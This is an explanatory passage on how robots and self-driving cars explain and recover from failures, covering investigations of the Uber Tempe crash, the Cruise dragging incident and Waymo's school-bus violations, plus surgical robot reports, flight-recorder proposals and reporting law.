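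These mistakes were also unusually easy to spot, because the pedestrian was in plain view and participants watched each scene three times with only the explanation changed. Kaufman and colleagues cite earlier work in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system. A false report about a gripper's motor would be even harder to catch, because the person would have nothing to compare it with. Nothing was wrong with the car in most scenes, though it had a flat tyre in two, so the study is mainly indirect evidence about failure explanations. Some of the network's explanations in Das and colleagues' second study may have been wrong, but Das and colleagues compared only average scores, which don't show whether anybody noticed.

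*Who Should I Believe?* (2025) studied a family healthcare robot whose information contradicted a person's memory. Participants tended to side with the robot and most often assumed the person had misremembered or overlooked something. Many who suspected a malfunction were still likely to follow the robot's recommendation. This overtrust occurred whether the robot gave little or much information about its performance, so more transparency doesn't reliably prevent it.

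### Explain or recover?

The betting results suggest that a company should spend its money on recovery first. A robot that picks up the bottle on its second attempt finishes the job and, at least in those videos, loses no trust. Explanations take up people's time and attention, and engineers have to build them. LeMasurier and colleagues inserted their assumption checks by hand. Recovery doesn't always require knowing the cause either, as Bonin and colleagues found with the key and the door. Some participants in LeMasurier and colleagues' work also thought a robot should try to solve a problem itself before reporting it.

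But a robot can't refill its own screw bin or reach a shelf that is too far away. When it needs help, a bad explanation may lead the helper to fix the wrong thing, and the robot will then fail again. The best evidence that explanations help comes from such cases, particularly when the helper can't see what is wrong or what the robot was trying to do. When the problem is obvious, such as when the robot couldn't pick up an object, a short request for help is enough.

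A robot that recovers by itself should therefore usually not interrupt the people around it to explain the failure, unless the failure affects their safety or they would mistake it for a success. It should still record the failure for an engineer. If a gripper drops one cup in five but always picks it up again, the customer may be satisfied while the gripper wears out.

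## What have failures in safety-critical systems shown?

When a robot injures or kills someone, investigators need to work out what its sensors detected, how its software processed that data and why the robot acted as it did. They also need to check whether the company reported all of this. Some of the clearest public evidence comes from self-driving cars, which store much more data than most robots.

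### A pedestrian with changing labels

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The main account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents and recommends changes but can't impose them.

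From the car's own data, the NTSB reconstructed how the software labelled the woman and where it expected her to go:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
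| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Directly in the car's way |

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions. Without them it couldn't calculate how she was moving, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane like a car or a cyclist. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and it wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

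The sensors detected her early enough for the car to stop, but the software didn't identify an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking hard about two seconds before impact.

The car reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so a monitor that only checks whether each component is running would probably have raised no alarm either. But the changing labels were a warning. Sentinel treats inconsistency between a policy's successive plans as a sign of trouble, and a similar monitor could have counted the label changes and raised an alarm while there was still time to brake. We can't tell from one crash how many false alarms it would have raised, because labels may change just as often for harmless objects in the dark.

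The software's response also failed. When it detected an emergency that called for very hard braking, it waited one second before braking so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It didn't alert her when this second began. Uber said it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car perform unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. In Tempe the delay used up most of the remaining time. The software still didn't brake hard afterwards, because its designers allowed that only if it would prevent a crash completely. Instead, 0.2 seconds before impact, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator had been looking down until about a second before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

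This design relied on an attentive operator for safety. Uber had cameras that could show whether operators were watching the road, but the NTSB found that Uber rarely checked. A few months before the crash, the company had also reduced the crew from two people to one. It had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with that braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

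Uber could have foreseen the situation. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators said they occasionally met people crossing outside crosswalks. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, to allow for such crossings, and to brake without the delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This is decent evidence that the new software handles this crash, but Uber tested the changes together, so the simulation doesn't show which of them were needed. Finding out would require simulating the crash with each change alone and then with combinations of them.

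### A collision the car misjudged

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi struck her at 18.6 mph, according to Smart Cities Dive. According to Luu's notes on the official review, it stopped, then started moving again with her stuck underneath and dragged her 20 feet. She survived.

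The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the crash for Cruise and found that the robotaxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian before the first car hit her (IoT M2M Council, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*). Up to that point it had done better than the Uber car. It then failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position (Carrier Management, 2024). Because of these errors, it drove on instead of making an emergency stop.

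The car detected the collision but misdiagnosed it, and its response suited the wrong diagnosis. Pulling over makes sense after a minor collision because it clears the lane. A rule that kept the car still after any collision until a person had checked would have needed no diagnosis. It would also have blocked traffic more often, but that is reasonable if the alternative is sometimes driving over somebody.

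Cruise was responsible for the reporting failure. On 24 October, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permits for driverless cars. According to Cruise's own statement, one reason the department gave was that Cruise hadn't disclosed, in a meeting the morning after the crash, that the car had moved forward and dragged the woman. The company then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review what it had told regulators. Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024) reports that the firm found Cruise had tried to send regulators a 45-second video that included the dragging, but that only part of it was sent because of "internet connectivity issues". Even if a bad connection explains the incomplete video, it doesn't explain why nobody told the regulators about the dragging.

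Cruise's chief executive resigned and the company dismissed nine other executives, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise published the review and Exponent's analysis, but Stanford CIS (2024), a centre for internet law, notes that the analysis is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Outsiders can't fully check the three reported errors against the car's data.

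### A repair that didn't end the failures

Waymo's robotaxis have repeatedly driven past school buses that were picking up or dropping off children, though they haven't hit anyone in these incidents. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals and to stay stopped. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened an investigation on 17 October 2025. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), media reports prompted the investigation.

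Waymo gave its own diagnosis in December in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that Waymo deployed widely in mid-September changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly conclude that it was blocking the bus and drive on to get out of the way.

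Waymo says it found the first known case, from 22 September, through its own monitoring. Its engineers identified the behaviour in October after noticing that such events had become more frequent, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November. The diagnosis is plausible and specific, identifying both the conflicting goals and the change that exposed the conflict. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the problem. The Austin school district had documented 19 incidents by the time Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company about a fix. Not every incident leads to a citation, so the two counts may be consistent, but some of the incidents may have had another cause.

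One later incident evidently involved a different mistake. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped in Austin for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles.

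The car responded correctly at first by stopping and asking for help, much as a robot using KnowNo would. But KnowNo's guarantee holds only if the person always answers correctly, and this assistant didn't. The preliminary report doesn't include a reason, but the assistant may have had a poor view or misread the question. Waymo could guard against such mistakes by keeping the car stopped while its sensors detect an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant answers.

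Ekbatani (2026) reports in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January. At least four came after the November update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB later added an incident from 25 March to its investigation.

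On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. The inquiry covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified happened after the repair, and that it has not yet determined their causes.

Each car could have made the mistake less often after the repair even if the total was higher, because the later period was much longer. Eight weeks passed between the first known case and the completed repair, and almost a year between the repair and the new inquiry. Still, the repair clearly didn't end the failures. Waymo's diagnosis may be right about the first group of incidents but not cover the rest.

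Waymo also told CBS News that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers, who committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin before the school district reportedly reduced the number. Because there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars, testing this claim requires comparing violations per encounter with a stopped bus rather than total violations.

### Surgical robots and missing reports

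Much of the public evidence on surgical robot failures comes from short reports by manufacturers, hospitals and individuals, not detailed investigations. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analyses 14 years of such reports to the US Food and Drug Administration. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but individual surgeons and patients report voluntarily, and many events probably go unreported.

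Such a collection is useful for finding out what kinds of failure happen, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often they happen. If hospitals report one malfunction in ten, 1,000 reports represent 10,000 malfunctions. If they report half, the same 1,000 reports represent only 2,000. A rise in reports could come from worse robots, more operations or more conscientious reporting.

The cause of an injury during robotic surgery is often uncertain. A surgeon usually controls the robot's instruments directly, so an injury report alone doesn't establish whether the robot, the surgeon or the operation itself was responsible. To distinguish these causes, an investigator would need records of both the surgeon's commands and the instruments' movements.

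### What makes an account auditable

An account of a failure is auditable if someone outside the company can check it against records made at the time. In the Uber case, the Volvo's standard control modules stored 8 to 15 seconds of data around the impact. The module that recorded the activity of the Volvo's own safety systems had no data on them because Uber had switched those systems off. Only Uber's system had recorded the labels and predicted paths. Without that data, the NTSB could have established how fast the car was going but not why it failed to brake.

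Uber supplied this data itself, but investigators confirmed that it agreed with the Volvo's modules, which had recorded some of the same information about the car's motion. This doesn't verify the labels, which only Uber's system recorded, but the overlap would have made it harder for Uber to alter the record without leaving a contradiction.

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka propose that all robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It would store sensor data, the robot's decisions and the information on which the robot based them. An ordinary crash recorder lacks that last part. For a learned policy, it is also the hardest of the three to provide, since a log of thousands of hidden states doesn't explain the robot's decisions. An investigator could still use such a log to rerun the policy on the same inputs, provided the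 company had kept the exact version of the software.

IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from 2021, sets testable levels of transparency for different groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. Investigators need detailed recordings, while some of the levels for users require the system to be able to explain what it has just done. A household robot that explains its actions but keeps no records could therefore score well for users and badly for investigators.

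### What the law asks for

In the United States, a 2021 NHTSA order requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving. On 23 January 2026, for example, a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report on 28 January, according to NHTSA (2026). The order sets a five-day deadline for such a crash.

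These reports may include very little about the software. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reprints Waymo's description of a collision in Atlanta in September 2026, where another car hit a stationary robotaxi from behind. The description covers the vehicles' movements, the damage and an alleged injury, and states that the robotaxi was driving itself. It doesn't include what the robotaxi detected or which responses its software considered. Those details matter little in a collision like this one, but a similar description of the Tempe crash would have left out the changing labels.

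A recall report must also describe the defect. The form has a separate field for the cause, which Waymo left blank in its school-bus report, but it explained the mechanism under another heading. At the time of the Tempe investigation, NHTSA invited companies that tested automated cars to assess the cars' safety and submit the results, but federal rules didn't require it. The NTSB recommended making it mandatory.

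Carmakers elsewhere face more explicit recording rules. UN Regulation No. 157 requires cars with automated lane keeping to record when the system switches on or off and when it asks the driver to take over. Investigators can use this data to establish whether the person or the system was driving, which is often the first question after a crash. The regulation doesn't require cars to record the reasons for the system's decisions.

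The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, and their providers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. Most of it doesn't apply directly to road vehicles, which have their own approval rules. The act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them, which the organisation using the system must provide. None of these rules requires the machine itself to explain a failure.

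### Logs, diagnoses and explanations as evidence

The operator of the Uber car told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let her flag unusual events. But the tablet's log contained no input from her in the 19 minutes before the crash, and a streaming service's records showed that a video had been playing on her phone. The NTSB accepted these records over her account. The tablet and the streaming service had logged events automatically as they happened, before anyone had a reason to assign or avoid blame.

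A log can still mislead investigators. In the Uber car's dash camera video, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who went to the site at the same time of night could see much better than the video suggests. Similarly, the entry "vehicle" in the car's data accurately records what the software computed, but it describes the woman incorrectly. Investigators have to know whether a log entry is evidence of what the software computed or of what was actually there.

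A diagnosis is an inference, so it needs more support than a log entry. Waymo's explanation of the conflict between two goals may follow from its data, but the public can't see that data. Outsiders can only test the diagnosis indirectly, by seeing whether the repair works, and the incidents after November 2025 are a reason to doubt that the diagnosis was complete. Retellings add errors. Luu compared five news stories with the Quinn Emanuel review and suspected that four were written by people who had never read it.

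An explanation from a language model is even weaker evidence, because it adds an inference without adding any observations. If a model had explained the Cruise crash from the car's own conclusions about the collision, it would have repeated the car's errors about where the woman was and which part of the car had hit her. The explanation would have been false even though it accurately reflected the information the model was given. With the full video, the model might have noticed the dragging and pointed an investigator to the right few seconds, but the investigator would then cite the video as evidence, not the model's explanation.
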